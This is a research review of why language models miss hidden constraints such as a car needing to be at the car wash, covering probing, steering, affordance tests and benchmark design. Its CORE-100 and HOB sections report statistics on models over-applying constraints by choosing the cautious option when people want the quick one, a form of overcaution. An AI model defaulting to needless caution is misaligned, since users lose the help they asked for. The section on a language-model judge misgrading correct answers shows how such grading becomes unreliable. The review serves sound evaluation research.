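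These results give little reason to think that pictures or video alone will fill the gaps in text. But none of the studies used questions with a hidden constraint, and the matched comparisons used fairly small or old models.

Text-only training still seems to leave some gaps. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), models matched people on the more abstract features of concepts but fell well behind on those connected with sensation and movement. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on verbal associations even for abstract concepts, and that larger models were no closer to people. Part of the gap may come from how researchers word their prompts. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that sensory cues in a prompt can shift a text-only model's representations towards those of models trained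 on images or sound.

### Learning from space and action

Some prominent researchers want to build systems that learn mainly from the physical world. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes two of them. Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, says language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time". Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. He uses "world model" in a stronger sense, to mean something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

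Tong, LeCun and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality". A camera records the car in a scene even though everyone knows it is there. Footage of someone driving to a car wash shows the car arriving, and footage of someone leaving home on foot shows the car still in the driveway. People still choose what to film, though, and few would film a pointless walk to a car wash. Acting provides feedback that text and video don't, because an agent that walked to the car wash would find that it had no car to wash.

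The opposing argument is that the world shapes what people write, so a good enough learner can infer much of what they leave out. Nobody needs to write that a house is bigger than a person, because people often write about walking into houses. The Othello network learned to represent a board from lists of moves alone. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that training on text alone gives models abilities that later help them interpret images. It also gives an example where adding more visual descriptions to the training text made answers about colour worse, so the most useful text isn't always the text that describes how things look.

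The car wash question requires little physical knowledge. A model needs to know that cars stay where people leave them, which it could learn from text, video or experience. It also has to connect the car's location with the person's wish to have it cleaned. A system that could perfectly predict every frame of a video of the walk would still need to know why the person was going, and text often gives people's reasons, while video seldom does.

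## Do language models represent which events are physically possible?

People seldom write about chilling a drink with either snow or fire, though only snow would work. If text can't teach physical limits, a language model should treat the two alike. A model that distinguishes them has learned something about what is physically possible.

The answer bears on all four explanations of the car wash error. If gaps in text are the main problem, models should confuse impossible events with unusual ones. If models answer from surface cues, their judgements should follow word associations. The other two explanations can be right only if models have some grasp of physical limits, because a model can't apply a limit it hasn't learned.

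### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

The drink examples come from *Shades of Zero* by Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), who wrote 70 sets of phrases, each with one ending for every category in the table. A group of 149 people sorted the phrases into the categories, and another 50 rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

| Category | Meaning | Chilling a drink using... | People who chose this category | Average likelihood |
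|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and common | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Possible but unusual | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any world | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

The last two columns are averages over all 70 sets. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. For example, people called 36% of the "improbable" phrases probable.

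Hu and colleagues then measured the *surprisal* of each ending, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it. They tested five models, from a small GPT-2 to Llama-3 with 70 billion weights. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and differences in how common the endings were didn't explain the pattern.

The same probabilities, estimated by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, didn't separate the four categories. But OLMo-7B, a language model, came to separate them while training on the same text. The text therefore contained information about what is possible that simple counts didn't reveal. This is strong evidence that text can teach at least some physical limits.

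### When word associations mislead

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models can tell possible from impossible events in individual cases, which average surprisal doesn't show. It compared pairs of sentences that used the same words in a different order. Five models gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher" in 93% to 98% of such pairs. They did worse on pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but one is less likely. The models ranked the likelier event higher in 74% to 84% of these pairs, compared with 95% for people.

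The scores also depended heavily on which words a sentence contained. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" tended to get similar scores. As a result, a sensible sentence with rare words could score lower than an absurd one with common words.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, used this weakness to build a harder test. They compared a possible event that had an unexpected word with an impossible event that had a related word:

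- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.
- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.

An explorer could conceivably issue a parking ticket, but a brake couldn't. However, the word "brake" is associated with "car". On pairs of sentences like these, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Larger models didn't do better. In the Pythia family, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance at any size, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, or at any stage of training.

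The surface-cue view predicts this result. However, sentence probability is a poor measure of what a model represents, because it also depends on word frequency, style and topic. A model could encode that brakes don't write parking tickets and still assign "brake" a high probability in a sentence about a car.

### Difference vectors

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, therefore looked at hidden states instead. They took pairs of sentences from the *Shades of Zero* materials that differed only in the ending, such as one about baking a cake in an oven and one about baking it in a freezer. They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They then subtracted one hidden state from the other and averaged the results over all the pairs:

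v = average of [h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

Here h is the hidden state at one layer. The subtraction removes much of what the two sentences share, such as the cake and the baking. Averaging over many pairs weakens details specific to one pair, such as the oven and the freezer. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states that tends to separate probable events from impossible ones. Lepori and colleagues call it a *modal difference vector*, because philosophers call questions about what is possible "modal". They computed one for each pair of categories and chose the best layer by cross-validation, which means testing on sentences left out of the calculation.

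To classify a new pair, they measured how far each sentence's hidden state lies along the vector. If a and b are the two sentences, the method picks a as the probable one when

h(a) · v > h(b) · v

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results.

They tried this on 11 models from four families, using three sets of sentences by other researchers. One set had events that are impossible for biological reasons, such as a person being born with two wings. The laptop and parking-ticket sentences came from the other two. In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors distinguished every pair of categories in these sets at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. They also worked on pairs like the parking-ticket sentences, where word associations systematically made sentence probability an unreliable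 guide.

Results were mixed for models with fewer than two billion weights. In these models, sentence probability distinguished probable events from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. Two billion may not be a general threshold, because four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and their age and training text may matter as well as their size.

The success on misleading pairs is also limited to one kind of event. A brake that writes parking tickets is an object doing something only a living thing can do, and Lepori and colleagues class such events as inconceivable. Their sentences about physically or biologically impossible events had no misleading associations built in. The study therefore shows that the vectors can work despite such associations when an event makes no sense, but it did not test whether they can when an event makes sense but breaks a physical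 law. Washing an absent car belongs to this untested group, since it is physically impossible and "car" and "car wash" are closely associated.

### The hardest distinction comes last

The distinctions appeared in the same order with increasing model size, more training and later layers. Models first distinguished inconceivable events from all others, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Hu and colleagues had also found, using surprisal, that the distinction between improbable and impossible events appeared late in training. Children follow a similar path, since young ones often say that unusual events can't happen.

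This order gives the fourth view some support. Unusual and impossible events are both rare in text, so a model has to learn the difference from indirect evidence, and it learns it late. But the models did learn it, which rules out the strongest version of that view.

Lepori and colleagues also asked whether the vectors reflect people's uncertainty. They measured each sentence's position along three of the vectors and used those three numbers to predict how people would classify it, fitting the prediction on the other sentences. They did the same with sentence probability. Some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B follow, with the predicted and actual share of people who call each event possible.

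| Event | People | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly change from row to row, while the predictions from the vectors follow people's judgements closely and are less certain where people disagree. The vectors also predicted people's answers better than sentence probability did across the full sets of sentences.

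It is less clear what the vectors encode. Positions along the probable–improbable vector correlated well with people's ratings of how likely an event was and less with anything else. The improbable–impossible vector, which comes closest to marking a physical limit, correlated with several things, including likelihood, how easy the event was to picture and whether the sentence was grammatical.

### A preliminary test of cause

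Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what a model writes by adding them to the hidden states of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, while the models completed 30 sentence openings.

Steering changed some completions as intended. Given "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma normally continued with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events, its completions included "video game" and "snake". But when the researchers steered Llama towards inconceivable events, its completions still had someone hitting a ball with a bat or a club.

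On average, the new text had higher surprisal under the original models when the steering was towards improbable events, higher still for impossible events and highest for inconceivable ones. But steering that just made the models write worse would also raise surprisal. Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and asking people to classify the new sentences would make it more convincing.

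### What objects can be used for

Research on *affordances*, the actions that an object makes possible, is a more practical test of physical knowledge. For example, someone can dry wet feet with a shirt but not with glasses, though few people have written about either. In 2019, *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* concluded from more than 200,000 human annotations that language models learned only the associations that people had explicitly written down.

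*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used 18 short stories in which somebody needs to do something, such as dry their feet after wading in a lake, and compared suitable and unsuitable objects for the task. An older statistical measure had rated both kinds of object as equally unrelated to the story, so simple association did little to distinguish them. BERT and RoBERTa showed no sign of distinguishing them either, but GPT-3 assigned the unsuitable objects lower probability, or higher surprisal. Its surprisal accounted for only about a third of the effect of suitability on people's judgements of which stories were sensible.

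Later models did much better on a similar task. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) asked people and models to replace a missing tool with one of four objects. Two of the wrong options were associated with the tool. For example, a saucepan could replace a hammer to drive a nail, but a screwdriver or a saw, which also belong in a toolbox, could not. In the second of two experiments, people chose correctly 88.2% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.7%, and GPT-4o 86.0% when it had to assess each object before choosing.

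In its written answers, the older model, GPT-3.5, rejected a swimming cap for carrying water without a glass because swimmers wear it to keep water out. But the same property lets an upturned cap hold water in, a connection GPT-4o made every time. Both models did very badly on the task of cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The correct answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that without having handled a ruler, it may be hard to know that it can cut soft food.

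A model that is told an object's name can answer questions about its use from memory. To prevent this, Jiang, Yang and colleagues hid the object in *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) and let models ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about its material, shape, size and surface. The models then had to pick the object's use from eight candidates. The best of the 15 models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded in 45.9% of games, about 20 percentage points below people.

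Part of that gap arises because the models often asked questions that did little to narrow the choice. A simple program that always chose the question expected to narrow it most reached 51.2%. The models' score therefore understates how much they know about materials and shapes.

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to choose an object for an unusual purpose and identify the part that makes it work, such as the hard, narrow tip of a key that can open a sealed box. Ten models often chose a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the correct part and its physical properties. Larger models and step-by-step prompts helped only a little. An automatic process produced the answer key, so some answers marked wrong may describe another way of doing the task.

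The affordance tests suggest that models have learned far more than the associations people write down, but that their knowledge is less complete when a question requires more detail. The car wash question, which names both the car and the car wash, requires very little.

### Preconditions in planning

Planning tasks come closer to the car wash because whether an action is possible depends on what has happened before. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained versions of Gemma-2-9B on two such tasks. In Blocksworld, a robot arm stacks blocks and can pick one up only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In Logistics, aeroplanes carry packages between places, and a package can be loaded onto an aeroplane only if both are in the same place, which is a presence constraint.

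The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and added every conceivable next action in turn, most of which broke a precondition. They trained probes on the hidden states to predict whether the added action was allowed. The probes were almost perfectly accurate from the middle layers on.

The models' output probabilities looked much worse. After training on the shortest plans, a model ranked every allowed action above every forbidden one in only 9% of Blocksworld plans and 4% of Logistics plans. After training on random sequences of allowed actions, the figures were 80% and 82%. The taxi networks also did better after training on random journeys than on shortest routes.

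Emami and colleagues see this as a gap between what the models represent and what they generate, which fits the view that models can represent a constraint without applying it. But a model shown only the shortest plans should give a low probability to an allowed action that wastes time. The plans these models generated were almost always valid, so the low ranking scores don't show that they generated forbidden actions.

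Another result is more relevant to the car. Of the facts the researchers probed for in Logistics, a package's location was the hardest to read, although the probes easily detected whether an action was allowed. This may be partly because "the package is here" is false for most places, which makes such probes harder to train. Still, the result suggests that a model could encode that an action won't work even if the object's location is harder to read.

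These models were trained on thousands of valid plans, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the encoded information changed the plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, which had no such special training. After the model had reasoned about a planning task, a probe could identify its next action 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This shows that the model's choice was partly predictable before it acted, but not that the model had checked whether the action's preconditions held.

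### From a stated event to the model's own advice

In most of the sentence studies, the text states the whole event and the model only has to react to it. The car wash question states nothing impossible, since people clean cars and walk 50 metres every day, and even arriving at a car wash without a car is ordinary. The impossible event is washing a car at the car wash while it is still at home, which comes up only if the person follows the advice to walk.

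To notice the problem, a model has to work out where the car would be if the user walked, connect this with the wish to wash it, and recognise that the two are incompatible. Modal difference vectors are relevant only to the last step. A model could classify "Someone washed a car that was somewhere else" as impossible and still recommend walking, because it never represented that outcome when choosing its answer.

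An experiment could use the vectors to find out where the process breaks down. Researchers would first state the outcomes in full, for both washing the car and buying a gift card:

| | Washing the car | Buying a gift card |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Someone drove to the car wash and washed the car there. | Someone drove to the car wash and bought a gift card there. |
| Walking | Someone left the car at home, walked to the car wash and washed the car there. | Someone left the car at home, walked to the car wash and bought a gift card there. |

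Only walking to wash the car is impossible. If the probable–impossible vector captures this, the sentence describing it should stand out from the other three. Comparing the gap between driving and walking across the columns would control for any general effect of the word "walked" or of mentioning that the car stayed at home.

The researchers would then leave the outcome unstated. They would give the model the original question followed by "You should walk." and measure the hidden state at the full stop, then repeat this with "You should drive." and with both answers to the gift card question. If the vector picked out the stated outcome but not the advice, the model would seem able to recognise the impossible event without working out that its advice leads there. If the vector also picked out the advice, but the model still recommended walking when answering for itself, the model would be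 failing to use the information.

To test whether these hidden states affect how the model judges the plan, researchers could add the question "Will this plan work?" after the advice to walk, then shift the hidden states at the earlier full stop towards "probable". If they do, a model that had objected to the plan should stop objecting, but its answer about the gift card should stay the same.

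## Does a correct answer show that the model took the constraint into account?

A model can recommend driving without working out where the car would be if the person walked. In Wunderlich's test of 53 models, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Both answers counted as correct. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, Sonar repeated the argument every time but chose walking.

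Jo's follow-up study scored the recommendation and the reason separately. Under one set of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 6 of 20 answers and mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash in 7, but did both in only 2. In the other four "drive" answers, the search for reasons found no mention of the constraint. The model may still have taken it into account, because Jo searched for set phrases, which can miss unusual wording, and a model may use a fact without mentioning it.

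A model can also answer correctly out of a general habit, which is harder to spot than a strange argument. Questions with hidden constraints usually set a quick or cheap option against a more cautious one that takes more effort, and the cautious option is correct. A model that always picks the cautious option will therefore answer these questions correctly without considering any constraint. To expose the habit, researchers also have to ask questions in which the quick option is right.

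### Scoring questions in pairs

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose scoring each question together with a version that lacks the constraint. Let pA be how often a model chooses the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies, and pR how often it chooses the same action after an edit has removed the constraint. For the car wash, pR is how often the model still says "drive" when the person only wants a gift card. The model's *selectivity* is the difference:

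S = pA − pR

| Habit | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says "walk" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Says "drive" only when the car must come along | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model misses the constraint at a rate of 1 − pA and over-applies it at a rate of pR. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of its accuracy on the two versions:

(pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

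Ordinary accuracy counts only the questions in which the constraint applies, so it equals pA. The difference between the two measures is

pA − (1 + S) / 2 = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2

Ordinary accuracy exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the over-application rate and the missing rate, so it overstates the performance of any model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them.

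On Li, Zhang and colleagues' 100 paired scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, giving it a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Its perfect ordinary accuracy exceeded its balanced accuracy by 0.09, half its pR. Going by its most common answer to each question, it never missed the constraint but over-applied it in 19 scenarios.

### Presence constraints are the hardest

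Before building those pairs, Li, Zhang and colleagues had tested for the same failure in situations other than the car wash, using the 500 prompts of their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). The prompts combine four kinds of salient cue with five kinds of hidden constraint. The cues are that something is close, quick or cheap, or that its name sounds right, as a petrol station's might to someone with a flat tyre. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models, and a language model graded the answers.

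| Kind of constraint | What goes wrong with the tempting option | Example | Average accuracy when the constraint applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | An object isn't where it must be | The car isn't at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | A step or time limit rules it out | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | The business doesn't offer the service | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
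| Capability | The method can't do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | Something it depends on has failed | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

The models' scores on presence constraints ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Presence may be harder because the tempting action is possible in itself. A sofa's weight prevents someone from carrying it, but a person can walk to a car wash, and the only problem is that they have left the car behind.

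In 19 scenarios that came with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, average accuracy also rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3%, although the correct answer stayed the same.

HOB also has 141 rewrites that remove the constraint, but they change too many other details to be useful for measuring selectivity. In its car wash pair, one person wants a clean car before a road trip tomorrow, and the other wants a gift card for a friend's birthday. A model might tell the first person to drive because of the words "road trip". In a sample of 100 pairs, the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. HOB is still useful for showing which constraints models miss.

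### One word apart

For that purpose, Li, Zhang and colleagues built CORE-100, the set of 100 pairs on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp. The person can carry a lamp by hand, but a couch is too heavy to carry, so the person has to move it another way. The goal, the options and the rest of the wording stay the same. The researchers required the two versions of each scenario to differ in length by at most two words and to share most of their characters. They also varied which option came first.

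Claude, a language model, drafted the scenarios, and people decided which to keep. Five trained raters answered each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters chose the action that respected the constraint in the version where it was present, and at least four chose the quick option in the other version. Two more annotators had to agree that the edit had changed only the intended fact. After three rounds, 100 of the 141 candidates remained.

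Each scenario also has a version that states the constraint outright and another that adds an equally long clause without stating it. The researchers gave all four versions to ten models in July 2026, seven times each. The table uses only the two versions that make up a pair.

| | Chose the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applied | Chose it when the constraint was absent | Selectivity |
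|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
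| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstated every model's performance, by between 4 and 11 percentage points. Ranking the models by selectivity instead of ordinary accuracy moves Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 correctly answered more of the questions where the constraint was present than Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-120B did, but it was less selective than either.

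The pairs also confirm that presence constraints are especially difficult for models. Models respected them in 73% of trials, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other four kinds, but over-applied them about as often as the others, so a greater reluctance to choose the cautious option doesn't explain the gap. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 16 presence scenarios. When the constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, while GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of trials and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of seven models to prefer to drive to a car wash 100 metres away in the distance tests. It was right in 48% of the presence trials, so its success on the car wash question was a poor guide to how it would handle other presence constraints.

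A model that over-applies a constraint may still represent the situation well, because wrongly ignoring the constraint can be the worse mistake. Someone who drives 50 metres to a car wash to buy a gift card still comes home with the card, while someone who walks there to wash the car has to go back for it. If the wasted walk is ten times as bad as the needless drive, driving is the better advice whenever the chance that the car is needed is more than one in eleven. But in every constraint-removed scenario, at least four out of five raters preferred the quick option, so a model that often chooses the other one is more cautious than people seem to want.

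### Why the human score is too high

DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity was slightly above the human raters' 0.867, but this doesn't show that it does as well as people. The researchers used the raters' answers, but not the ten models', to decide which scenarios to keep. At least four of the five raters had to agree on each version, so the raters' selectivity on every scenario the researchers kept was at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, however confusing other people might find it.

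The same pool of raters also served in all three rounds, so some answered revised versions of scenarios they had seen before. For a fair comparison, new raters would have to answer the finished set.

This selection is an advantage for judging the models, though, because when a model's answer to a CORE-100 scenario differs from the answer key, it also differs from the answer of nearly everyone who rated that scenario.

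### A grader that enforced a missing constraint

In CORE-100, the model chooses between two labelled options, so a simple program can read its answer. Studies of open-ended advice often use a language model as a judge instead, and it seems natural to tell the judge what the question tests.

Li, Zhang and colleagues checked whether this is safe. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 whose choices they already knew. When GPT-5.4 saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded every answer correctly. They then added a description of the scenario that stated the constraint, and used the same description for every version, including the one with the constraint removed. GPT-5.4 still graded the 360 answers to the other versions correctly, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct constraint-removed answers as wrong. It also marked the 24 incorrect constraint-removed answers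 as wrong.

A study that graded its pairs this way would report that models almost always over-apply constraints, whatever they answered. Earlier findings of heavy over-application therefore need checking if a judge received the same description for both versions. This problem does not affect CORE-100's own results, because it used no judge.

HOB's judge received a note that the rewritten prompts had no constraint, so this error doesn't directly apply. But when two people regraded 300 answers, they agreed with the judge on only 87% and 75% of the constraint-removed answers, compared with 89% to 97% of the others. An earlier version of the paper reported that 12 of 14 models did worse without the constraint, but that result deserves less weight than the over-application on CORE-100.

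Other tests have no constraint-removed questions. Every request in SaliTrap, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, contains something impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. BrainBench's car questions and Wunderlich's test also have no constraint-removed versions. A low score on these tests still shows that a model missed constraints, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model might give the same answers if the constraints were removed.

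### Is the question itself ambiguous?

Some people think that the car wash question has no single correct answer, because the car might already be there and nobody would normally ask the question if the car obviously had to come along. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay on the puzzle, replies that a listener should assume the usual circumstances unless the speaker mentions others. In this case, the listener should assume that the person is with the car, that the car works, and that the person wants it washed nearby.

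Both sides rely on Grice's idea that speakers cooperate. People expect a question to have a point, which favours assuming an unusual situation, but they also expect a speaker to mention anything unusual, which favours assuming an ordinary one. These principles alone don't settle which situation to assume, so it makes sense to ask how people actually answer.

Rapidata surveyed 10,000 people for Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, and 71.5% of them chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models chose driving at a higher rate over ten attempts.

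Critics object to how Rapidata collected the answers. Wunderlich describes the participants as having "two buttons and no time to think". Rapidata places short surveys in mobile apps, where people can answer one instead of watching an advertisement. It screens out spam, but people gain nothing by answering correctly.

Carelessness could explain much of the result, depending on how careless people answer. If everyone who paid attention chose driving and the rest picked at random, 57% of participants must have picked at random, since half of them would choose "walk" by chance. If careless people all chose walking because the distance was short, 28.5% would be enough. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities from a considered view that the car might already be there. It also had no gift card question, so it can't show how many people chose driving because of the car.

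CORE-100 answers the objection better. At least four out of five raters thought that the constraint settled each scenario that contained one, so ambiguity can't easily explain a model's failure to account for it. Models still missed more than a quarter of the presence constraints. In a scenario about whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

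The original question may deserve more of the criticism. One of the candidates that failed CORE-100's human checks, even after a rewrite, has the same number as HOB's car wash scenario. The published list doesn't record which version failed, so the problem may have been with the gift card or an added clause. But if this is the same scenario, the question that started the debate didn't meet the researchers' standard for clarity. A single "walk" in reply to it is weak evidence against a model, much weaker than the pattern across many clearer scenarios.

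### Had the models seen it before?

A model can also answer correctly because its training text included the question. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, told IBM's magazine that the viral version no longer works as a challenge because models have learned it from sites such as Reddit.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an NVIDIA technical report, describes a search for training prompts that resembled test questions. In collections of prompts for training models on human preferences, NVIDIA found foreign-language versions of "a widely shared short-distance travel puzzle", with the distance changed from 500 metres to 50. The report doesn't name the puzzle, but the description fits the car wash question. NVIDIA kept these prompts out of its training data, but other developers may have used similar collections without noticing such prompts.

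*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this problem. *Test-data contamination* means that the training data contain the test question or a close copy, so the model can remember the answer. *Task contamination* means that the data contain many questions of the same type, so the model can learn the pattern. A model that has seen dozens of puzzles about car washes, tyre shops and petrol stations might learn to say "drive" whenever a short trip involves a car, without considering whether the car is needed.

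Paired scoring partly protects against both. A remembered "drive" raises pA, but if the model also answers the gift card question with "drive", pR rises too and selectivity doesn't improve. This protection disappears once the gift card version is also in the training data, and several papers have now printed it.

Training on the puzzle is unlikely to explain the earliest successes. Wunderlich published the test on 19 February 2026, four days after Kévin's post, and by then Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models had chosen driving ten times out of ten. Four days is very little time to train a model on a new puzzle and release it. For models released later, a correct answer to the original wording is much weaker evidence that the model took the constraint into account.

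### What a better test would look like

High selectivity on new scenarios would rule out a fixed preference for caution and a memorised answer, but not word associations. A model could link "couch" with vans and "lamp" with carrying, and so get both versions right without working out what either object requires.

Researchers could test for it by changing two facts instead of one:

| | The car is at home | The car is already at the car wash |
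|---|---|---|
| The person wants to wash the car | Drive | Walk |
| The person wants to buy a gift card | Walk | Walk |

A model that always says "drive" gets three of the four wrong, and one that links washing a car with driving gets the top right wrong. A model that adds up separate cues might still get all four right if the weights happened to suit. The log-odds of walking, s, would help to detect this. Researchers would measure how much the goal changes s in each column and subtract one change from the other:

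[s(wash, home) − s(gift card, home)] − [s(wash, at car wash) − s(gift card, at car wash)]

If the goal and the car's location act as separate cues, the goal shifts the answer by the same amount in both columns and the result is about zero. If the model takes the goal and the location into account together, the goal of washing the car should push the answer strongly towards driving only when the car is at home, and the result should be well below zero.

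The test would need many scenarios with different objects, and the researchers should keep the scenarios private until the models have answered. New human raters should answer the same questions, and a program should read the choices. A result well below zero would be good evidence that a model's correct answers depend on the constraint. A result near zero would mean that even a model with a perfect score probably got it by adding up cues.

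## Is the hidden constraint represented inside the model, and does it drive the answer?

Paired questions can show that a model's answer depends on the constraint, but not how. To learn how, researchers have to examine the model's hidden states. Li, Krishnan and Padman did so in two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, and concluded that both represent the constraint but don't reliably use it. Their measurements are also consistent with some less interesting explanations.

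### Four conditions

The study used 100 scenarios from HOB. Each scenario had a version with the constraint present, a version with it removed, a version with an added sentence stating the constraint, and a version with an added neutral sentence of similar length. The researchers set four conditions and a pass mark for each.

| Condition | Test | Pass mark | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
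| Knowledge | A probe distinguishes constraint-present from constraint-removed questions | Over 80% correct | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | The probe works about equally well for both versions | Gap of at most 5 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing | The probe's reading predicts the model's preference | Correlation over 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair, constraint present | Patching in a state from the version that states the constraint favours the correct answer | Over +1 nat | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
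| Repair, constraint removed | The same patch has little effect | At most 1 nat either way | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

The probe and patching results come from layer 27 of 40 in Qwen3-14B and layer 20 of 24 in GPT-OSS-20B.

For routing and repair, the researchers measured the model's preference as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one. With natural logarithms, this difference is in *nats*, and each extra nat multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the tempting one by about 2.7. The patch raised the average odds from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1 in Qwen3-14B, and lowered them by about 7% in GPT-OSS-20B.

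### Situation or wording?

The probe for Qwen3-14B classified 189 of 200 questions correctly. In each round it was trained on only 160 questions, with 5,120 numbers for each, so it could have picked up almost any consistent difference between the two versions. It couldn't succeed by memorising scenarios, but it could have learned wording that recurs across them, such as phrases that remove the constraint by making the trip an errand for somebody else.

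This could easily happen with HOB's pairs. Li, Zhang and colleagues, including all three researchers, later audited 100 of HOB's 141 constraint-removed rewrites. Only four pairs met the group's CORE-100 standard for minimal pairs, and the typical pair differed by 18 token edits.

The 100 audited pairs may not be the 100 used for probing. But if the probed pairs came from the same 141, at most 41 of them were not audited, so at most 45 could be minimal. The two studies also seem to have used the same or very similar rewrites, because accuracy on the constraint-removed questions differs by less than four percentage points for each of 14 models.

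The obvious check is to train a classifier on the words alone and see how close it gets to 94.5%. Li, Krishnan and Padman report no such baseline. Their layer-by-layer results offer a partial substitute:

| Layer | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 77.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| 7 | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| 16 | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 88.0% |
| 27 | 94.5% | – |

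In GPT-OSS-20B, nearly all the information the probe detects is present by layer 4. That seems early for a model to have worked out that a car left at home can't be washed, and is roughly what we would expect if the probe were detecting wording. The slower rise in Qwen3-14B is better evidence that the probe detects more than wording, though later layers may just represent the question's topic more clearly.

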